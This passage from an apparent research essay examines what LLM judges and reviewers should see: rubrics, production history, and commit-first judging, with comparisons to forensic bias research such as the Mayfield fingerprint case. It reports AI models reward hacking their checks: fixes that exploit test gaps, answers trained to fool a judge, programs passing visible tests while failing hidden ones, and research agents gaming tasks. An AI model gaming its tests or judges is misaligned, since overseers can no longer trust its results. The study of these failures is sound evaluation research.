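Some developers already show reviewers the tests that the producer's work had to pass. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to fix software. When a fix passed the tests, a judge examined both the code and the program that had tested it. The fix earned no reward if the judge classed it as a successful hack. Other judges looked for fixes that exploited gaps in the tests, and for hidden tests that relied on assumptions the task didn't support. A reviewer would struggle to make either check without seeing the tests.

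But the rules and the scores are not enough by themselves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. A monitor that learns about correctness only from the checker cannot tell which accepted answers are really correct, even if it has every question, answer and verdict and all the model's internal values, because this record is compatible with different accounts of which ones are. This resembles the argument about study contracts, except that here the monitor knows what the checker accepted and lacks independent knowledge of what is right.

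### Accuracy on ordinary work

Rules can also help a judge when nobody has gamed them, but how much they help depends heavily on who wrote them. In the RubricBench comparison described earlier, human-written rubrics improved all seven judges far more than model-written ones did.

Zhang and colleagues had the annotators write their rubrics without seeing the answers, so the rubrics could not simply describe the winning answer. They compared the human criteria with those from five methods for generating rubrics automatically. The generated rubrics included 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion.

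In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing information and ask for it. The largest differences were on safety questions, where judges using generated rubrics were right 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using human rubrics.

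Model-written rubrics can make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with one it had written from the question alone. They also tested Llama 3.1 405B and repeated the comparison on PPE, a larger set of pairs in which people had chosen the answer they preferred.

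| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the question and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

When the rubric came from the question alone, the drop was 10 to 16 points in all four comparisons. Adding sample answers recovered most or all of the loss, but only GPT-4o on JudgeBench then did better than with no rubric. To refine the rubrics, Shen and colleagues split up any criterion that more than two of the eight sample answers met. They also removed criteria that overlapped or that favoured answers from a weaker model over those from a stronger one, and adjusted the weights so that related criteria did not count several times over.

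The researchers suggest that generic criteria distract the judge or add noise. The scoring method may also have lowered accuracy. A judge with a rubric picks the answer with the higher total, so a rubric that both answers satisfy equally produces no winner. If the researchers counted ties as errors, that could help explain why accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

Shen and colleagues also explain mathematically why adding criteria may not help. They treat each criterion as a noisy vote for one of the two answers. Suppose there are m criteria with equal weights, each leaning towards the better answer by an average of μ, with noise of variance σ². If the noise in any two criteria has correlation ρ, their upper bound on the probability of a wrong verdict simplifies to

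P(wrong) ≤ exp( −½ × mμ² ÷ [σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)] )

Every extra criterion lowers the bound when ρ is zero, but when ρ is positive the bound levels off as m grows, because new criteria tend to repeat the mistakes of the old ones. The formula also requires μ to be positive. A criterion that favours worse answers reduces the average lean and can do more harm than good.

The RubricBench results fit this account. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of generated rubrics from four to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. When they increased the number of human-written criteria from two to eight, its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.7%.

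RubricBench and JudgeBench still have conflicting results on whether an ordinary model-written rubric helps, since all seven judges in RubricBench improved at least a little. The reason may be that good and bad rubrics cancel out, as Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) suggest in *C2*. They had two small models write several rubrics for each question, and GPT-5 graded the rubrics. On 300 questions with at least one good rubric and one bad one, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 62.4% with a random one, 74.7% with a good one, and 49.3% with a bad one. The other model showed the same pattern at lower accuracy.

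These figures probably exaggerate the value of a good rubric. GPT-5 graded each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so a rubric could earn a high grade by pointing to the preferred answer. But the result shows that these judges follow bad rubrics as well as good ones.

Kawabata and Sugawara then trained both the rubric writer and the judges. The judges learned to call a rubric helpful or misleading before using it, and to judge without it if they called it misleading. Their average accuracy across four benchmarks was 78.5% for the Qwen model and 58.3% for the other, compared with 74.7% and 55.0% for similarly trained judges that had no rubric. This is some evidence that a reviewer can learn to question its rules, but the rubrics were written to help the judge, and no producer had trained against them.

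### Having the rules without following them

A judge may also have a good criterion and fail to apply it. In one RubricBench case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer because its explanation was better.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much verdicts depend on the answer being judged. They collected verdicts from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on whether medical answers met individual HealthBench criteria. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the question or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, which weights passes and fails equally, was between 80% and 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary accuracy is less informative here because always predicting the more common verdict would have been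 right 76% to 89% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, and a classifier could learn to recognise the hard ones from their wording. For example, answers will often fail a criterion that asks for an exact drug dose, whoever grades them.

Bagaria and colleagues changed the answers and the criteria separately. They first compared pairs of answers to the same question, one written to meet a criterion and one written to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It did the opposite in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. They then kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion's meaning. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

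The second test probably makes the judge look worse than it was. An answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it. In most of the cases where the verdict stayed the same, the judge had failed the answer both times. The first test's result is harder to discount, although a small model also wrote those answers, and some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, despite the researchers' manual checks. Stronger judges may do much better, but a designer who gives a reviewer the rules could run the same two tests to see whether the reviewer's verdicts depend on those rules.

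## Withholding the request and the production history

A reviewer may know the production history, which is how the producer arrived at its output, as well as the grading rules. The history includes the producer's reasons for its mistakes, and a reviewer who has read them may accept a mistake because the reasons sound convincing. This is a form of anchoring, in which early information pulls later judgments towards it.

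In the ibuprofen case, the producer's notes might say that half of a dose leaves the blood in about two hours, so four hours between tablets is enough. The two-hour figure is roughly true, and it makes the false sentence about timing look well founded. The rubric leaves timing out and contains no such argument.

A designer can give reviewers the grading rules without showing them the production history. For software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate reviewer who starts from the acceptance criteria and the finished work, because a model that reviews code in the same context where it wrote it has already committed to a plan and explained its choices.

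### A judge that shares the author's history

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, varied the history while keeping the rules the same. One model played both author and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored and commented on the essay, and the author rewrote it. Both roles had the same rubric, which covered conventions, depth, details and style, and each could see either one or three earlier rounds. Human annotators scored the essays with the same rubric but saw no history.

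When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The gap appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Another copy of the judge, which had the rubric but no history, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

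The amount of history can't explain this pattern. Scores were less inflated when the judge saw three rounds and the author saw one than when both saw one, even though the judge had more history. The researchers suggest that two copies of a model with nearly the same input misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 starting essays, the experiment may have missed small gaps in the settings where it found no significant one. And because the human annotators used the same rubric, it could detect misapplied rules but not missing ones.

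### Checking claims without the draft

An earlier method hides the draft itself during part of the check. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model write a draft, list questions that would test its claims, answer them and then revise the draft. In the "joint" version, the model answers with the draft in its prompt and can repeat the draft's errors. In the "factored" version, each question goes into a separate prompt without the draft. For example, if a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the new prompt contains only a question about where she was born, and the model can answer Chicago.

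| Task and measure | No check | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier lists, share of items correct | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Harder lists, share of items correct | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Short questions with several answers, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score out of 100 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, but on three of them most of the improvement came from simply asking the questions. The wording of a question can also reveal what the draft said. On the harder lists, yes-or-no questions that contained the claim led to a precision of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for open questions.

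The model still needs the draft afterwards to find disagreements. When Dhuliawala and colleagues added a step that compared each answer with the draft, the biography score rose to 71.4. Factored verification therefore resembles commit-first judging, in which a judge fixes its own answer before seeing the candidate's.

### The same work in a new conversation

More recent experiments show that a model can judge the same work differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches to fix software faults and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. They measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passed the software's tests was rated higher than a randomly chosen patch that failed.

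The figure was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the original conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Failing patches gained the most from the shared conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference, which fits the small effect of names in the medical study described earlier.

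Developers could easily miss this problem in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same conversational formats, as if the patches were its own, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a reviewer only on another model's work would overestimate how well it reviews its own work.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The result is the blind spot:

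blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message)

The blind spot is the percentage drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. A drop from 60% to 21%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct their own errors within the same conversation when prompted to reconsider.

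Tsui had inserted most of these errors. When models were shown mistakes they had actually made, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A new session removes the anchor but doesn't add knowledge, so it probably helps less with mistakes models actually make than the larger figure suggests.

*QED* (2026), a paper on a system that writes mathematical proofs, describes a similar limit. A session that had written a flawed proof tended to accept it. Moving the check to a separate call removed the history, but the same model still often missed subtle flaws. The paper gives no figures for either observation.

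### When the history helps

A producer's reasoning can also expose an error. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges to accept or reject answers with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of factual questions, a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered only 23.2% correctly. The published results imply these rates:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
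|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning made the weak judge more likely to accept answers and the strong judge more likely to reject them. The strong judge became more accurate overall, but mainly because most of the answers were wrong. The same change could have made it less accurate on a set of mostly right answers.

Strong judges could be persuaded too. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, supplied the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers with the reasoning than without it. Judges also reacted to how well the reasoning flowed. When Tu and colleagues added true but irrelevant statements to the start of the reasoning without changing the answers, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. The judges had to give their verdicts immediately, so a judge that could work through the problem first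 might be harder to sway.

Telling a model to disregard the history may not be enough. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a helper model that works out what the user wants before the assistant replies. On two of three tasks, letting the helper see the assistant's earlier messages made the final answers less accurate than having no helper. Instructing it to rely only on the user's statements did not close the gap. Removing the messages worked better. A version of the system that did this raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4% in a set of difficult programming conversations.

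Those conversations suited the method because the user's messages contained the whole task. In a customer service test, the results of earlier actions appeared only in the assistant's messages, and an assistant that lost all those messages completed none of the tasks. A reviewer can also need the production history. The research agents in HackBench often gamed their tasks through a single command, which a reviewer might not be able to infer from the finished result. One compromise would be to show the reviewer the producer's actions but not its explanations.

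### Four ways to review the same work

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers with different amounts of this background. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each artifact then received five planted errors, 150 in total, including wrong facts, contradictions and important omissions.

The same model reviewed every artifact under four conditions, three times each. A program matched its findings to the planted errors. Song summarised the results with F1, the measure that HackBench also uses. Here precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found:

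F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a review reports four problems, and one of them matches one of five planted errors. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/5 and F1 is 22%. If only recall were measured, a reviewer could score well by objecting to everything. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but they also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy after revision did not improve significantly. They made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different model family.

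Song's results were as follows, with F1 averaged over individual reviews.

| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact only, new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2%, 25.0%, 23.7% |
| Artifact and request, new session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8%, 20.8%, 26.9% |
| Full history, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7%, 28.6%, excluded |
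| Full history and first review, same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7%, 22.5%, 23.9% |

The artifact-only reviewer had the highest average, but it ranked first only in the first run. Across the available runs, its lead was statistically significant over the second same-session pass (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not over reviewers who had the request (p = 0.057) or a single same-session review (p = 0.26). The significant difference was absent in the third run.

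Song excluded one same-session run because 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so they may not have been the model's unedited output. Including that run would have made all three differences significant, so the conclusion depends heavily on the decision to exclude it.

Song reports that the reviews also differed in language, with the same-session reviews in Korean and the new-session reviews in English. The matching program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted what the English reviews found. On the other hand, the model may reason better in English.

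The artifact-only reviewer found 19% of the planted omissions, and the reviewer with the request found 13%. This is surprising given the previous section's findings on missing items, but the request had not necessarily specified the missing material, and Song did not test the difference.

### Withholding the requirements

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an October 2026 follow-up in which three other models reviewed the same artifacts. Each model reviewed them both with and without the original request, which contained the requirements.

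| Reviewer | F1 with request | F1 without | Change in F1, points | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (top tier) | 32.3% | 32.1% | −0.2 | −1.1 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (middle) | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | −1.4 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (lightweight) | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | −0.9 | +3.9 |

All three models found slightly more planted errors without the request, but with slightly lower precision. Song suggests that a reviewer who can't check the work against stated requirements has to assess its quality directly, and so notices other faults. This is plausible, but Song did not test any of the changes for statistical significance. The table also omits 14 failed review sessions, eight of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash without the request. Counting them as reviews that found nothing changes the F1 gains to 0.9 points for GPT-5.4, 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and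 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pattern by tier disappears.

GPT-5.4's small average change also combines large, opposite changes on different types of work. Without the request, its F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on scripts. There were only ten artifacts of each type, so these differences could be due to chance. Alternatively, requirements may help with reviewing code, where they define what a program must do, but distract from errors in a talk.

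The follow-up also tested pairs of reviews. In the first run, a pair of artifact-only reviews found 56.7% of the planted errors when one was by Claude and the other by GPT-5.4, and 42.7% when both were by Claude. The difference was significant, but GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 artifacts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a significant difference. The mixed pair's advantage may therefore have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. None of these reviewers had the request, so the result provides little evidence about pairing reviewers who know different things.

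### Why this is not yet a test of the grading rules

Song's comparisons are closer to a direct test than the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which the two sets of judges had different tasks. Song's reviewers looked for errors in the same artifacts under both conditions. But the experimenter withheld the request, not the grading rules. The producer had no grading rules to follow, and the errors were added to its work afterwards, so none of them came from gaming.

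The scoring also penalized the kind of finding a rule-blind reviewer is supposed to contribute. If a reviewer reported a real fault that nobody had planted, the matching program counted it as a false alarm. The program could also credit a finding that pointed to the right line but described a different problem. Song did not check the matches by hand.

Even in the best condition, reviewers found an average of less than 40% of the planted errors per review, so a difference of two or three points could easily have arisen by chance.

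Several comparisons also changed more than one thing. The same-session reviewer had the whole production history, while the artifact-only reviewer had neither the history nor the request. Even the comparison of the three outside models with and without the request had a second difference. The prompt with the request described the artifact as an AI's output, while the other prompt did not say who had written it. A reviewer might look for different faults in work it knows came from an AI.

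### An experiment that would isolate the rules

The direct test suggested earlier needs answers from a producer trained against the rubric, so the medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues collected before and after training would be a good starting point. A reviewer would see each answer in a new session with the user's question but no production history or score. Its task would always be to report anything that made the answer unfit to use. Half the reviews would include the rubric, and the prompts would otherwise be the same.

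Adding a rubric also makes the prompt longer, so some of the reviews without one could include neutral text of the same length to check whether length alone affects the result.

The sample would need answers with harmful errors that the rubric doesn't cover, answers that received credit for required content they lacked, and sound answers. Doctors who had not seen the rubric could identify the first group, and other doctors could check the credited criteria to find the second. Researchers should report the detection rate for each of these two groups, along with the share of sound answers that reviewers rejected. In a single F1 score, a loss on missing content could offset a gain on uncovered errors.

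The study would also have to be much larger than Song's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 faulty answers in each condition for each kind of fault. They could use fewer if the same answers appeared in both conditions.

Repeating the reviews with the production history included would show whether the history adds to the effect of the rules or mostly overlaps with it. Another version could give reviewers the rubric and tell them to look for faults it doesn't cover. If they found as many errors outside the rubric as reviewers who hadn't seen it, and still caught more missing content, there would be little reason to withhold the rules from this kind of reviewer.

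## Disclosing the rules after a first judgment

A reviewer can judge the work and record a verdict before reading the grading rules, so that the rules don't influence the first judgment. Forensic scientists have debated this kind of ordering for nearly two decades, and researchers have recently tested a version of it on LLM judges. They delayed something other than grading rules, so their results apply to rules only by analogy.

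### The fingerprint on the bag

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. An FBI computer searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared these with one print from the bag and concluded that it came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief agreed.

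The Spanish police told the FBI on 13 April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI's identification. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to another man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

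The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) found that the two men's prints were unusually alike, with as many as ten points where ridges end or split in nearly the same arrangement. A search of millions of prints for the closest match can turn up a print this similar from the wrong person when the true source isn't in the database.

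The resemblance was only part of the explanation. After finding those ten points, the examiners began to reason backwards from Mayfield's clear print to the blurred one from the bag. His print led them to believe they saw further features in the blurred one that did not exist. To prevent this, the Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners document what they see in a crime-scene print before comparing it with anyone's.

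The second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. Some outside experts said this had tainted the check, but the investigators found no compelling evidence that it had, partly because the court's expert made the same mistake without any pressure to agree with a colleague. That comparison is limited, because the court's expert was asked to review the FBI's identification and so also knew its conclusion from the start.

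Background information about Mayfield played a smaller part. The examiners did not know he was Muslim when they made the identification. By the time the Spanish police disagreed, they knew this and also knew he had represented a convicted terrorist. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have reconsidered the identification more sceptically if the suspect had not had these characteristics.

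These two influences need different remedies. An examiner never needs to know a suspect's religion, so a laboratory can withhold it permanently. But the examiner has to see both fingerprints to compare them, so the laboratory can only delay showing the suspect's print. Grading rules are more like the print, because a reviewer needs them to find some faults, but they may mislead the reviewer about others.

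### Experts who changed their minds

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the Mayfield case to test whether background information sways experts. They recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each one, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real investigation in 2000. A colleague then showed the examiner the pair again, presenting it as the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point that year but did not know that this was the test.

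The five were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints, but four changed their conclusion. Three now called the pair a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five people is a very small sample, and the study had no control group that saw the old prints again without the story. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves unprompted, and in later research on repeated examinations they repeated only about 89% of their identifications. If that rate applied here, the chance of at least four changes out of five would be about 1 in 1,500. Even if the prints were hard enough for examiners to change 30% of their decisions unprompted, the chance would be about 3%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the figures are little help in estimating how often examiners are swayed in normal work.

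Dror and colleagues defend the sample differently, arguing that even if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the additional ones had changed their minds, roughly 10% would still have proved susceptible (the exact figure is 8%). They also acknowledge that the context was strong. A colleague had in effect told the examiners the right answer, and it would be reasonable to believe a colleague about such a famous case.

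Dror and Charlton then ran a follow-up with milder, more ordinary context. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs they had judged before, four matches and four non-matches. Half the pairs came with no context, and the other half came with a remark, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The experts changed four of the 24 decisions that came with a remark and two of the 24 that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four changes in the first group were away from a match. None of the 12 former non-matches became a match when the context suggested one, so the follow-up did not reproduce the kind of error that put Mayfield in jail.

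Many practitioners had doubted that there was any effect. Charlton, who ran a police fingerprint laboratory in Britain, was certain that the examiners would not change their minds and urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, describes continuing resistance and answers three common objections. Practitioners often take a warning about bias as an attack on their honesty, but honest and competent people are biased too. Many believe that experience protects them, but Dror argues that it can strengthen their expectations. Others think they can set biasing information aside by willpower. The 2006 experiment is direct evidence against this last belief, because its examiners had been told to set such information aside.

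The evidence for some effect now extends beyond those 11 examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that counted 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines, but describes the field as still in its infancy.

### Linear sequential unmasking

In 2008, a group of scientists and lawyers proposed "sequential unmasking" for DNA evidence. An analyst would interpret the crime-scene sample and write down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst could then change any part of that interpretation, but would have to record the changes.

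Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, a letter written with several colleagues, objected that a record makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, adds limits. The examiner works in this order:

1. Examine the crime-scene evidence alone and document its features.
2. State how confident each of these judgments is.
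3. Look at the suspect's sample and compare the two.
4. Revise the first analysis only within set limits.

The letter suggests several possible limits on changes. A laboratory could cap their number, or allow the examiner to add features but not remove any. The limits could also depend on the examiner's initial confidence. An examiner could fairly easily revise a judgment first marked as tentative, but reversing a confident one might require a blind review by another examiner, or the laboratory might prohibit it. The letter argues against banning all changes, because a suspect's print can draw attention to a genuine oversight. The proposal is based on reasoning about known errors, and the letter reports no experiment comparing the limits.

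An expanded version from 2021, LSU-E, covers forensic decisions in general, including those that involve no comparison with a suspect's sample. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts receive only information relevant to their task and always start with the evidence itself. They then receive other information in order, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, would examine the body before hearing anything else about the death. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, adapt the method for everyday laboratory casework.

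That example is contentious. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, point to the death of George Floyd, whom a police officer had held down by the neck. The pathologist chose not to watch the video of the arrest before the autopsy, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point of an investigation, and that nobody should hide or ignore them at any stage. They suggest a different check: imagine the same events with the people's identities swapped, and ask whether the conclusion would change.

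Their objection is strongest where the first examination can't be repeated. An autopsy alters the body, and a pathologist who doesn't know where to look may lose evidence. A reviewer of a written answer or a program can return to the same text after learning more, so a delay does much less harm.

Delaying disclosure may also achieve less than its supporters hope. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants decided whether single gunshot deaths were, for example, suicides or homicides. Those who saw the autopsy findings first later changed their conclusions to fit the background information, so the order made no difference to their final conclusions. Such changes could be reasonable, since one gunshot wound often reveals little about who fired. The researchers expect order to matter little when the evidence itself is nearly uninformative or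 decisive.

### Judges that answer first

Commit-first judging applies a similar order to LLM judges. The judge writes its own answer to the task before comparing it with the answer under review. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, introduced the method as a remedy for a judge that a model had learned to fool during training.

Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school mathematics questions in a format that left little room for reasoning. The same model judged those answers without seeing the correct ones, and training then favoured the kind of answer it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, because the wrong ones had become more convincing. The share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

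Several obvious remedies failed. In an audit of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem independently before scoring and to reject when in doubt. On the full test of 1,319 questions, a panel of three judges from different model families accepted 55% of wrong answers, even though all three had to agree.

The commit-first version let the judge see the candidate but required it to write "My answer:" and a solution before comparing the two. The judge could accept the candidate only if it matched that solution. False acceptance fell to 1.2%, or about one of the roughly 90 wrong answers in the audit. Hiding the candidate until the judge had solved the problem gave nearly the same rate on the full test, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

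Zhou derives a limit on false acceptance from the judge's own ability. Suppose that the candidate is wrong and that the judge works out its answer independently. The judge will accept the candidate only if it arrives at the same wrong answer, and to do that it must have failed to solve the problem. So

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − share of those problems that the judge solves

This judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it had compared each candidate with an independent answer, it should have accepted at most 7% of the wrong ones. It accepted 71.9%, about ten times that limit. Although it was told to solve the problem for itself, it cannot have been comparing the candidate with an independent answer.

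Zhou's two setups differed in whether the judge committed first and in how a candidate was accepted, though Zhou describes the first as the only difference. The judge with the ordinary instruction gave a score and could use its discretion, while the commit-first judge could accept only an exact match. Part of the improvement may have come from removing that discretion.

The benefit was smaller for programs, where two correct solutions rarely look the same. Zhou generated 16 programs for each of 120 problems and selected the ones the judge preferred. An 8-billion-parameter judge passed the selected programs at a rate 37.8 percentage points above their true pass rate. Committing first reduced this excess to 22.7 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first raised the excess from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

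Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research and suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer. Committing to a rubric calls for caution, because the rubrics that models write often leave out criteria that human experts would include, and the judge would then be committed to assessing the work without those criteria.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

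Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, asked whether developers already use commit-first judging and what happens when the judge is mistaken. Gozel examined 27 default judge configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and set aside three for subjective tasks. None of the other 24 used the method. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, similar to the instruction that had failed in Zhou's experiment. All nine were copied from a single prompt and share its typing error.

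In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks. Each run had 12 rounds of eight programs, and the two best programs in each round were the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score was its pass rate on visible tests, and the other half came from Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge in one of the standard configurations. Gozel counted a program as "diverged" when it scored at least 0.8 but failed held-out tests, which were hidden from the judge and not used in selection.

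| Task | Judge | Diverged programs out of 96, first and second run | Final share of held-out checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Standard | 90 and 93 | 0.667 and 0.667 |
| Merging intervals | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Parsing durations | Standard | 37 and 41 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Parsing durations | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 0.958 and 0.667 |

The first task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged intervals with a gap of one, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. No visible test covered that case. The judge found the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave the program full marks because of that line. In the commit-first runs, the judge wrote its own solution beforehand. The solution Gozel recorded was correct, and no faulty program scored well.

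On the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly formed durations. Commit-first judging then rewarded programs that made the same mistake. In one of the two runs, the programs settled at 0.667 on the held-out checks, the same score as the judge's own solution, while the evaluator gave them an average score of 0.99. In the other run, the programs recovered and ended with a higher score than the judge's solution.

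Gozel proposes running a cheap test in advance by having the judge attempt the tasks itself and checking its answers against tests it has never seen. Three attempts at each of the four tasks cost about 15 pence with Opus 4.8 and 3 pence with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model solved the duration task. On the interval task, Haiku succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in only one. Haiku was also much harder to fool on that task, letting through four diverged programs out of 96 in a single run with the standard configuration.

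The advance test gave a clear warning about the duration task but a less clear prediction for the interval task. A judge that solves the interval task one time in three would usually commit to a wrong answer, yet commit-first judging worked perfectly in both runs. Three attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, so Opus may be better at the task than they suggest, or it may have been lucky in those two runs, in which case further runs would sometimes fail. Having the judge solve a task several times before relying on its answer would reduce this risk.

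The experiment is small in other ways too, with four short tasks and two runs for each of the main comparisons. On the two tasks not in the table, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, so there were no errors for the judge to miss. Gozel's preset rule for admitting tasks would have excluded all four, but the paper reports them anyway and calls the rule a design error. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and has published the run records so that others can check the results.

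### What each method delays

In each of these procedures the reviewer writes something down before seeing something else, but what the reviewer writes and what comes later vary.

| Procedure | What the reviewer records first | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Linear sequential unmasking | Features of the crime-scene evidence | The suspect's sample |
| LSU-E | An opinion based on the evidence itself | Other relevant case information |
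| Commit-first judging | The judge's own answer | Comparison with the candidate |
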